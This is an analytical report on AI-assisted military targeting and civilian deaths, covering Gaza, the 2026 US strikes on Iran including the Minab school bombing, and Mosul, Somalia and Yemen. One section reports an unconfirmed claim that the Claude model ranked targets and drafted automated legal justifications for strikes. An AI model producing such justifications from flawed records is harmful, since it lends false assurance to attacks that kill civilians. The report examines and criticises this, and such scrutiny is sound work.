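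The looser rules still seem to have mattered more for civilians, especially in the first weeks. They determined which targets could be struck, whether residents were warned and how many deaths a mid-ranking officer could accept. The number of munitions used each month fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November to fewer than 2,500 between February and May 2024, after the rules had tightened. By then Israel was also conserving bombs and most people had fled their homes, so the fall cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

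In its news release *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch argues that acting on a tool's recommendation without enough scrutiny would violate the laws of war if the attack harmed civilians. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may begin to treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. That warning fits the alleged use of Lavender's scores to identify fighters. But even a perfectly accurate list would not have settled whether killing one junior militant justified killing 20 other people. Officers told +972 that they applied a fixed number instead of considering that question in each case.

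## Iran 2026: a thousand targets in a day and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in Minab, a town in the south, where more than 150 people died. The building was still listed as military in American records, years after it had become a school. The argument over Minab was about that outdated listing, whereas the argument over software in Gaza was mostly about which people Israel chose to kill and how many others could die with them.

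A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and more than the roughly 900 that American officials counted in the whole Kosovo war. The pace then slowed. By 31 March, the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, fewer than the 430 a day that Israel struck in its first five weeks in Gaza. Radar Online's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026) quotes Hegseth giving a total of "more than 13,000" on 10 November.

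### What staff did with Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Google left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and Palantir took over. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist and author of a book about the project, described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war". Dots on a map mark places or objects, and each dot has details such as its coordinates, its elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. The US military has more than 25,000 Maven accounts.

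The software draws on more than 150 data inputs, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Staff can use it to find possible targets, rank them, match each to a weapon and plan the mission, including the fuel it needs. The plan then goes to later stages of review. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. He credits this to Reuters, but the article he links appeared on 20 March, before the administration was claiming even 11,000 targets.

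Maven's image recognition correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Military Times. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. These weaknesses probably had little to do with the Minab strike. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and the school was a fixed building on a site already in the database.

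### Claude and the legal justifications

Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti describes a modest role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents and Maven used the results. Hudson, summarising The Washington Post, says that Maven and Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets, but he does not say which program did what. Military Times gives Claude the largest role, stating that it ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted "automated legal justifications for each strike".

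Military Times cites no official or document for the claim about legal justifications, and neither of the other accounts includes it, so it should count as unconfirmed. The article may be describing what the software could do rather than what Central Command staff had it do.

If the claim is true, the danger is that a program drafting a justification from a target's record will repeat any mistake in that record. For the school, it would presumably have written a competent paragraph on why a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a military objective. That paragraph might reassure a lawyer with a few minutes for each target, although it would contain no new evidence about the building.

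The Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute by the time of the war. According to Hudson, Reuters reported in early March that Palantir had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven.

### How much labour the software saved

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in March that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war in Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran campaign, he said, one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

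Taken literally, this means that planners once spent 1.3 to 2.6 working weeks on each target. The one person in 2026 would have spent 2.4 minutes on each in a 40-hour week, or about five minutes working 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Sankar has a commercial interest in the comparison because he sells software, and he can't have counted all the work. Analysts had built up the list of Iranian targets over decades, and if somebody had to identify each building, it took them longer than five minutes.

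In a better-known version of the claim, about 20 people do work that once took 2,000. That would be a hundredfold saving, far smaller than the one in Sankar's example, and no public figures from the Iran campaign support it. It is unclear from either version which parts of the work are covered. Software that saves time on matching weapons to targets could free staff to check what is in the buildings. But if commanders use that time to plan more strikes, each building gets no more attention than before and possibly less.

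Better evidence comes from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike, who spoke anonymously to reporters. They said that preparing a list of proposed targets, including assessing how each one serves the operation's aims, had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

### Who approved the targets

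The name and rank of whoever approved the strike on the school are not public. Central Command, under Admiral Brad Cooper, carried it out. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and Pentagon officials had to choose strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. None of the officials' accounts suggests that anyone in Washington reviewed this building.

According to Albergotti, the naval complex beside the school would have been a deliberate target. Central Command keeps a long-standing list of such targets, which military lawyers can scrutinise. Reviewers would also recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures if something seemed odd. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The Los Angeles Times also reports that lawyers have traditionally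 taken part in the process. Both accounts describe normal practice, so they don't establish whether a lawyer read the record for this site or how long any lawyer had to review it.

A lawyer who did read it would have seen the target listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, which is plainly a military objective. Only asking how old the evidence was would have helped. The collateral damage estimate and the casualty threshold would probably not have revealed the problem either, since such estimates normally exclude people inside a building recorded as military.

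### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the same compound. These are the main dates that satellite pictures and officials' accounts provide:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the building and the rest of the compound |
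| By 2017 | Builders finish separate walls and entrances for the school |
| 2018 | A satellite picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices changes and records them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database |
| Before 28 February 2026 | Staff feed the site into Maven, still classed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it emerges as a recommended target for the first day |
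| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds |

The school could be found online, where it had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters also found it in a list of Iranian businesses. The analyst's 2019 note could have led to a correction, but it never reached the main database, the one that informs targeting.

CNN reported in July that there had been more recent warnings. According to Aydogan (2026), who summarises the report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets showed users alerts when they needed to verify information again. Three people familiar with the matter told CNN that commanders disregarded the alerts because they wanted to move quickly. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, and one of the three said it was "obviously old info".

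Analysts had updated some of the records before the war, starting with mobile and more dangerous targets. That order makes sense for tracking locations, since missile launchers move, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. Records had gone out of date in a similar way in Belgrade, where American databases kept the Chinese embassy's old address after the embassy had moved.

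The missiles hit the school on a Saturday morning, while about 260 pupils were there for lessons, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. A Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that a ship or submarine can fire from hundreds of miles away. No pilot was overhead to notice children in the playground and call off the attack, as the controller at Djakovica eventually did.

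### How many people died

Reported death tolls range from about 155 to more than 175. Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists these dead as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children among more than 150 dead.

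Other figures are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, according to an Associated Press article in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Aydogan cites the same media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, but seems to have misread 168 as the number of children alone. The catalogue entry for a 12 March statement by Human Rights Watch (2026) lists at least 175 deaths.

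The prosecutor's count is probably the best, since it is later than most of the others and includes a breakdown. It also matches the UN investigators' figures. They used a total of 178 deaths for Minab and a second strike combined, and subtracting the 22 deaths in the second strike leaves 156, the same as the prosecutor's count. This is not independent confirmation, because the UN figures also came from Iranian authorities.

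### Bad data, software or haste

Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. The Los Angeles Times published their fullest account, which appears to be the Bloomberg investigation that other outlets cite. CNN's reporting is separate, though some of the same people may have spoken to both CNN and Bloomberg. The officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described many small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

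Everyone agrees that the data was wrong. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures for the target lists. That account of where the mistake began is very well supported. The record was wrong before anyone fed it into Maven, so staff working with paper maps could have bombed the same building. Military Times reports that, according to CNN's sources, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

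Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Software may be able to catch such an error, but Central Command was using AI-enabled software, and nobody seems to have used it to make that search.

Officials involved in the investigation later said one reason was that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Anyone who saw the software combine 150 inputs into one tidy map could naturally have expected this, and a reviewer who did would have been less likely to check the date of a picture.

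Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often form working assumptions that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already found some such inconsistencies.

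Palantir's answer seems fair on the narrow point, since the program was never meant to check the data and so did not malfunction. However, the new function shows that such a check was technically possible within months, and both the company and the Pentagon could have foreseen that hurried staff would assume it was already there. Palantir was also close to its users, since several former senior military officials work for it, some of them at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running.

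CNN's account of the alerts complicates the case against the software. If commanders ignored warnings about old data, they might also have ignored one in Maven. Both accounts could still be accurate, because CNN does not name the platform that showed the alerts, and the commanders who set them aside may not have been the people who later worked through the list in Maven. In that case, a reviewer could have seen an entry with no sign of the earlier warning.

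Haste is a better explanation than the software for why the commanders ignored the alerts. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN the reason was "expediency". The officials in the investigation traced the urgency to the demand for a huge opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets.

The demand had a military reason. Iran could attack American bases and shipping, and any weapon destroyed on the first day could not be used later. That is a good argument for striking missile launchers at once, but a much weaker one for striking a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade and had an unverified record. Central Command could have hit the naval installation that morning and left the building next door until somebody had looked at a new image. The United States had also helped choose the date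 of the war, so it was largely responsible for the shortage of time.

Comparing an old and a new satellite picture of each target and searching for the place online would not have taken much work. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 50 analysts. The half-hour is an invented figure, and some sites would take much longer. Analysts had not managed to update every record before the war, but a commander who knew this could have limited the list to targets whose records they had updated.

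An analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier, but the record was still wrong in February, and haste that month can't explain why. Correcting it in 2019 would very probably have saved the school. Without that correction, the school's safety depended on somebody taking the time to check, and the demand for 1,000 targets made this less likely.

### The missing civilian-harm specialists

The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their specialists map where civilians live and work, assess whether any are likely to be at a target, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Their reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory.

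Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge of the cuts said that several teams lost roughly 90 percent of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left between them. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation said that no specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations.

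The second reason matters because a full team would not have helped if nobody had consulted it. But the cuts alone would have made it impossible to review the whole list. Assuming, for illustration, that each target took ten minutes, one person would need 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, or about a week of nonstop work. Ten people could do it in about 17 hours.

The officials were unsure that a review by the specialists would have raised questions about the site. Specialists working from the same old record might have missed the school too. But their job was to look for civilians, while the other staff were mainly looking for ways to damage the Revolutionary Guard, and a good map of civilian life in Minab would have included its primary school.

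### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission reported on two of the strikes of 28 February. The Human Rights Council had set up the mission, a group of independent experts, in 2022 to investigate Iran. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in each strike by launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and the standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. In the same report, the mission accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters.

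The second strike hit a sports hall and homes in Lamerd, also in southern Iran. The mission thought the weapons were Precision Strike Missiles, which scatter tungsten pellets over a wide area. Central Command denies striking the city that day.

The mission concluded that the school building in Minab was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or by blast from the naval base. This fits the American officials' account, in which the building was wrongly recorded as military. The mission found no evidence that the school was in military use. It judged that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, because it was aware of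 "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

According to the same article, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This doesn't fit the other accounts, and the American officials who described the investigation did not mention a commander. If the finding is right, somebody had recent information about the site as well as an old database entry, and the target may have been more urgent than a naval building would normally be.

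There is a strong case that the United States broke its duty to verify its target. A wall, a playground and a public website had identified the school for years. Commanders who strike from a distance have to rely on intelligence staff, but Völkerrechtsblog's *lessons learned from the minab school strike* points out that they must still assess how reliable the information is. Calling the strike a mistake, as several American politicians did, does not settle the matter. Lawfare argues that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself violate the law of war.

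The finding of a war crime is harder to support. Recklessness depends on what somebody knew, and the mission attributes that knowledge to "the US" rather than to any person. The ignored alerts are the best evidence of recklessness, since an officer who reads that a record is ten years old knows that it may be wrong. But nobody has shown that the approving officer saw an alert for this target, and he might have known only that some unspecified targets among a thousand were doubtful. Calling the attack indiscriminate is also odd, because the missiles hit the exact building they were aimed at. Lawyers also doubted the mission's reasoning in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) and in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, where Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

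The American government could have answered some of these questions but did not reply to the mission's requests for information, according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*. The mission also cited Hegseth's public statements as evidence that the administration had given civilian protection and compliance with the law a lower priority. Early in the war he had promised to do away with "stupid rules of engagement", but such remarks are little evidence of what anyone knew about this building.

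White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement addressed the evidence about the school.

### The unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials said. President Trump at first blamed Iran and later suggested that it might have Tomahawks, which it is not known to possess (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

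By early March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. Cooper then ordered a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was needed to examine the causes further, because the mistakes went back years.

Meanwhile, Central Command had not ordered the review that usually follows a notable strike, in which intelligence analysts examine all the available information. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Others said Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used it. A database with one ten-year-old error probably contains others, so not sharing the lessons with those commanders could have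 put other buildings at risk.

According to the officials, the investigation had been nearly complete for several months by September. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that he would not release the report before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the only evidence for the ignored alerts, the overreliance on Maven and the missing review is what officials have told the press.

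The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official says in the same article that the investigation is ongoing, and the 30 days will not begin as long as that remains the official position.

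## Did faster approval shorten legal review and raise civilian deaths?

Armed forces rarely disclose how long their lawyers spend on a target. No public source seems to give both the number of lawyers on duty and the number of targets they reviewed for any campaign from Kosovo to Iran. The closest available figure is from the Mansur strike of 2003, when staff had about 33 minutes for all their work, including any legal advice. The well-known 20 seconds in Gaza was the time an intelligence officer spent checking a name, not the length of a lawyer's review. It is still possible to calculate how the number of targets limits the time for each.

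### Minutes per target

If lawyers review targets at the rate that aircraft strike them, the average time for each is:

*minutes per target = number of reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ number of targets*

Suppose ten lawyers each work a 12-hour shift, or 720 minutes, on a day with 1,000 targets. They have 7,200 minutes between them, which is 7.2 minutes per target. The ten lawyers are invented, but 1,000 targets is roughly what American forces struck on the first day in Iran. At the average pace of other campaigns, the same ten lawyers would have had longer:

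| Campaign | Targets a day | Minutes per target for ten lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 78 days | About 11.5 | About 620 |
| Iran, first 32 days | About 340 | 21 |
| Gaza, first five weeks | About 430 | 17 |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 7.2 |

The calculation assumes that lawyers take no breaks and do nothing else, and that only one of them reads each file. It also assumes that they review every target on the day of the strike, which is probably wrong for Iran. Central Command had built its list over decades, and military lawyers could scrutinise it, as Albergotti reports. If the ten lawyers had spent 30 days on the list before the war, they would have had 3.6 hours per target. It is unclear how much of the list was new. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) credits the software with hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24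 hours, but the software may have been recalculating positions for sites that analysts already knew.

However, early review can miss later changes. A lawyer who approved the Minab compound as a target in 2012 might well have been right at the time, but that approval would have been no use once part of the site became a school.

Averages also don't show how many requests arrived at once. On the day of the al-Jadida strike, the coalition carried out an average of one engagement every 18 minutes for one Iraqi force. A single lawyer on duty might have kept up if the requests had come at even intervals, but troops who attack at dawn tend to need help at the same time.

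Approval can get faster without shortening legal review. A request that once waited six hours for a general in Tampa may have had only ten minutes of a lawyer's attention, and a lawyer in Baghdad could give it the same ten minutes. Delegating approval can even add legal reviewers if each new approving officer has a lawyer. Legal review probably shrank most for strikes approved by advisers near the front, who didn't have a strike cell's lawyers beside them.

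### Mosul before and after the directive

The directive of 26 December 2016, which let some advisers near the front approve strikes, came halfway through the battle for east Mosul. Airwars counted likely civilian deaths from coalition attacks in the city before and after that date. It classes deaths as likely if the coalition has confirmed the incident or Airwars grades it "fair".

| Period | Likely civilian deaths in and around Mosul | Deaths a day |
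|---|---|---|
| 17 October to 30 November 2016 | 98–101 | 2.2 |
| January 2017 | 169–195 | 5.5–6.3 |

The earlier figure comes from Airwars and the later one from its report for January, Hopkins (2017). The comparison exaggerates the change a little, because Iraqi troops spent the first two weeks fighting in villages outside the city. Even if all the earlier deaths had occurred in November, the daily rate would still have risen by about two-thirds.

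More bombing explains only part of this. Between December and January, declared coalition strikes rose by 26 percent in Iraq and by 33 percent in Mosul, while likely deaths in Iraq more than doubled. Likely deaths per declared strike in Iraq rose by more than half. This measure is rough because the coalition could count dozens of engagements as one "strike".

The timing is consistent with the directive having increased civilian deaths, and it fits the usual rival explanation poorly. In The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Air War Has Already Killed More Than 2,000 Civilians*, Colonel Scrocca, the coalition spokesman, said deaths rose because the fighting had moved to west Mosul, which was older, more crowded and more tightly built. But the ground assault on the west began only on 19 February, so it can't explain the rise in deaths in January.

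However, the stalled Iraqi offensive resumed in the same week, and by 8 January troops had reached the Tigris, which divides the city. Advancing troops request more air support, in streets where people are still at home. Townsend issued the directive to support such advances, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs. Reporting of deaths may also have improved, since relatives in recaptured districts could name the dead without fear of ISIS. RAND also found that the strike cells still approved the vast majority of air strikes. Comparing strikes approved by advisers with those approved by the cells in the same weeks and districts would come closer to isolating the directive's effect, but nobody has published such a comparison.

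A household survey gives a view of the battle that doesn't depend on news reports or strike logs. Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham (2018), in *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*, sent four doctors to 1,202 homes in 40 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, in March 2017 on the east side and in July on the west. They asked each family who had died since June 2014, and how. The rates below are calculated from their counts:

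| Reported cause | East: deaths per 1,000 people | West: deaths per 1,000 people | West compared with east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 9 (45 deaths) | 58 (156 deaths) | 6.3 times |
| Explosions | 17 (83 deaths) | 33 (89 deaths) | 1.9 times |
| Gunshots | 4 (19 deaths) | 25 (67 deaths) | 6.4 times |

(The article's text gives 167 air-strike deaths for the west at one point, but 156 matches its total of 201.)

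Air strikes were far deadlier in the west, where the whole ground assault took place under the new directive. But gunshot deaths rose just as steeply there, and American approval rules can't have caused that. ISIS snipers were also especially active in the west. The fighting as a whole was much worse for civilians, which supports Scrocca's explanation for the later months. In March, Los Angeles Times reporters watched surveillance video of fighters forcing families into a house. They also saw video of a man staff had decided not to bomb, who was holding a child in front of him. Brigadier General Uribe had chosen the videos to defend his procedures, but residents also described fighters using civilians as shields.

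The survey probably missed many deaths. Only families who had stayed throughout could take part, and interviewers couldn't reach households in which a bomb had killed everyone. In Zanjili, they passed 30 empty or destroyed houses while finding 30 occupied ones. The survey also can't show which air force caused the deaths it recorded. According to CIVIC and InterAction, no comprehensive public estimate divides Mosul's dead between ISIS, Iraqi forces and the coalition.

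Civilian deaths continued to rise after Trump took office. Airwars estimated about 80 likely civilian deaths a month in Iraq and Syria under Obama, and more than 360 a month in Trump's first six months. The coalition's count was much lower but also rose. By mid-July 2017 it had acknowledged 603 civilian deaths, 40 percent of them from Trump's first four months. That is about 60 a month, compared with 12 a month before he took office. Without the 105 deaths at al-Jadida, the monthly rate would still have almost tripled.

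In May, Mattis named two changes in the campaign. Trump had delegated authority "to the right level", and the coalition would now encircle ISIS in its strongholds, as it did in Raqqa. Encirclement could have raised civilian deaths even if every strike had gone through the old approval chain. Tom Malinowski, an assistant secretary of state under Obama, thought the change of tone also mattered, but he didn't know how to separate its effect from that of the move into crowded cities.

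Delegation could be lawful even if it did lead to some civilian deaths. The Cipher Brief argues that a junior commander must apply the same proportionality rule as a senior one, and that Townsend could take the authority back from anyone who used it badly. On that view, he made a reasonable military choice to give up some breadth of judgement for speed. This argument depends on senior officers finding out when a subordinate's strikes are killing civilians, but the coalition's assessments usually took months.

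### Somalia: looser rules, then Maven

In Somalia, approval rules and targeting software changed within nine months of each other. American forces had generally needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. In March 2017, Trump reportedly removed this requirement in parts of the country by designating them "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2020). His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. In December, the military brought Project Maven's image recognition software to the Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed.

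Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results (the deaths per strike are calculated from them):

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
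| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The change in the last row may be due to chance. It compares roughly 9 of 64 strikes with a little over 30 of 153, and if the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four.

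The dates are a bigger problem, because the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules and so is not a clean baseline for either change. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, including the rules and greater use of private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A military spokesperson said that it has "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes did, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The title of The Intercept's version of the analysis, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the order of events correctly, but readers could easily take it for a causal claim.

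The underlying counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 likely civilian deaths since 2007. The new analysis counts at least 104 in just four of those years, so it presumably includes weaker reports. The United States has acknowledged five deaths. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that others may have carried out some of the strikes Airwars attributes to American forces. It mainly concerns data for 2023, but the same problem could affect earlier years.

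Political decisions seem to explain the number of strikes better than software does. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden, and at least 190 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term. The military kept Maven when Biden took office, yet strikes became much rarer.

Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that no evidence shows AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is fair. It counts against Palantir's claim that its software is critical to protecting civilians. But looser rules were pushing deaths up at the same time, so a modest benefit from AI would not have shown up in the data.

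One incident suggests how image recognition can add a vehicle as a target without establishing who is inside. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

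### Afghanistan and Yemen

American commanders tightened their rules in Afghanistan starting in 2009. In March 2010 General McChrystal banned night raids by coalition troops unless Afghan forces were present. He thought the raids worked but turned too many Afghans against the coalition.

Lawrence Lewis was the lead analyst of the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which looked for ways that American forces in Afghanistan could harm fewer civilians. He told Airwars in 2017 that the data did not support many officers' assumption that protecting civilians made a mission less likely to succeed, but he gave no figures in that interview. A fall in deaths after 2009 would not by itself prove that the rules had caused it, because troop numbers, Afghan forces and the intensity of the fighting also changed in those years.

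The effect of looser approval rules from 2017 is just as hard to measure from single events. In April that year, American forces dropped a 21,000-pound bomb on an ISIS camp in eastern Afghanistan, apparently without direct White House approval. According to The Cipher Brief, no civilians or protected buildings were within reach of the blast. A commander with delegated authority can therefore use a very large bomb without killing civilians if the target is remote enough.

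American aircraft bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen from March to May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that used Airwars data on 884 air operations since 2007. The investigation found that the operations it covered in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president in the study. It linked the toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

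This ratio is weaker evidence than the Somali figures. It covers several countries and only a few months, so one or two strikes on crowded places could dominate it. It also depends on the count of dead combatants, which may be too low if an armed group hides its losses. A different choice of targets, such as ports or buildings in cities, could also produce a high ratio even if the approval rules had stayed the same.

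Night strikes caused the largest share of the civilian casualties in the study. Wes Bryant, the former air controller who later worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, explained that a suspect is easier to find when he is at home, where his family is too. Officers in Gaza gave a similar account of "Where's Daddy?".

### Which mistakes more time can prevent

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in work to which Lewis contributed, have pointed to two causes of civilian deaths that call for different remedies. Some targets are misidentified, and some people walk into the target area after a crew has fired. Extra time helps with misidentification only if staff use it to check a second, independent source, which nobody did in the weeks before the Chinese embassy bombing. Watching a house for longer may reveal a family inside, especially if someone has to go out for water. No check before approval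 can protect a person who walks into the area while the bomb is falling, though a controller can sometimes steer the weapon away.

Another pattern of civilian deaths has more to do with the choice of weapon than with approval. Airwars had repeatedly warned about strikes on one or two gunmen who moved in and out of view among houses. In December 2016 a coalition strike reportedly killed 11 members of a family after somebody saw a single fighter on a roof two houses away. Requiring a second general's approval would have helped in that case only if the general had questioned the need to bomb a house.

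### When slow approval costs lives

Lewis's finding comes from a war in which foreign troops needed villagers' goodwill, and it may not apply to the siege of a city. Colonel Scott Murray, who led deliberate targeting against ISIS until 2015, said the default limit for those strikes was zero civilian casualties. He thought it unfair to compare that period directly with 2017, because by then a bomb on Raqqa could help troops capture it. Kori Schake, a former White House official who had edited a book with Mattis, thought Obama's staff had been too careful. She doubted that officers became less careful without the White House second-guessing them, although she agreed that letting local forces call in strikes could kill more civilians.

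The best case for speed is Townsend's argument that a stalled battle also kills civilians. Jay Morse, a former military lawyer working for CIVIC, described a choice between a quick win with many civilian casualties and a slower one in which ISIS might harm more people. He thought both would hurt civilians.

The Mosul survey can be used to estimate how much delay would cancel out the benefit of fewer air-strike deaths. In west Mosul, air strikes caused 46 percent of the violent deaths that families reported. If slower approval had halved the monthly number of air-strike deaths, and other causes had kept killing at the same rate, monthly violent deaths would have fallen by 23 percent. The battle could then have lasted up to 30 percent longer, or about 39 more days, before total deaths reached the actual number. If slower approval had prevented only a tenth of the air-strike deaths, about six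 extra days would have cancelled the benefit.

So the argument for speed is strong only if careful review saves few people and stalls the troops, and nobody knows whether that was true in Mosul. The calculation also assumes that snipers and mortars would have killed as many people in the later weeks as in the earlier ones. It leaves out soldiers' deaths and hunger, which would probably have made a longer siege worse.

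A delay before an assault is different, because deaths rose sharply once the offensive in Mosul began. The surveyed families lost 0.6 people per 1,000 each month while ISIS held the city unchallenged and 10.8, or 18 times as many, during the offensive. On those figures, far fewer people in the city would have died during another month spent studying buildings and planning escape routes before the attack than during another month of fighting. But ISIS would also have had another month to dig in, and Townsend blamed the group's two and a half years of preparation for part of the toll in west Mosul.
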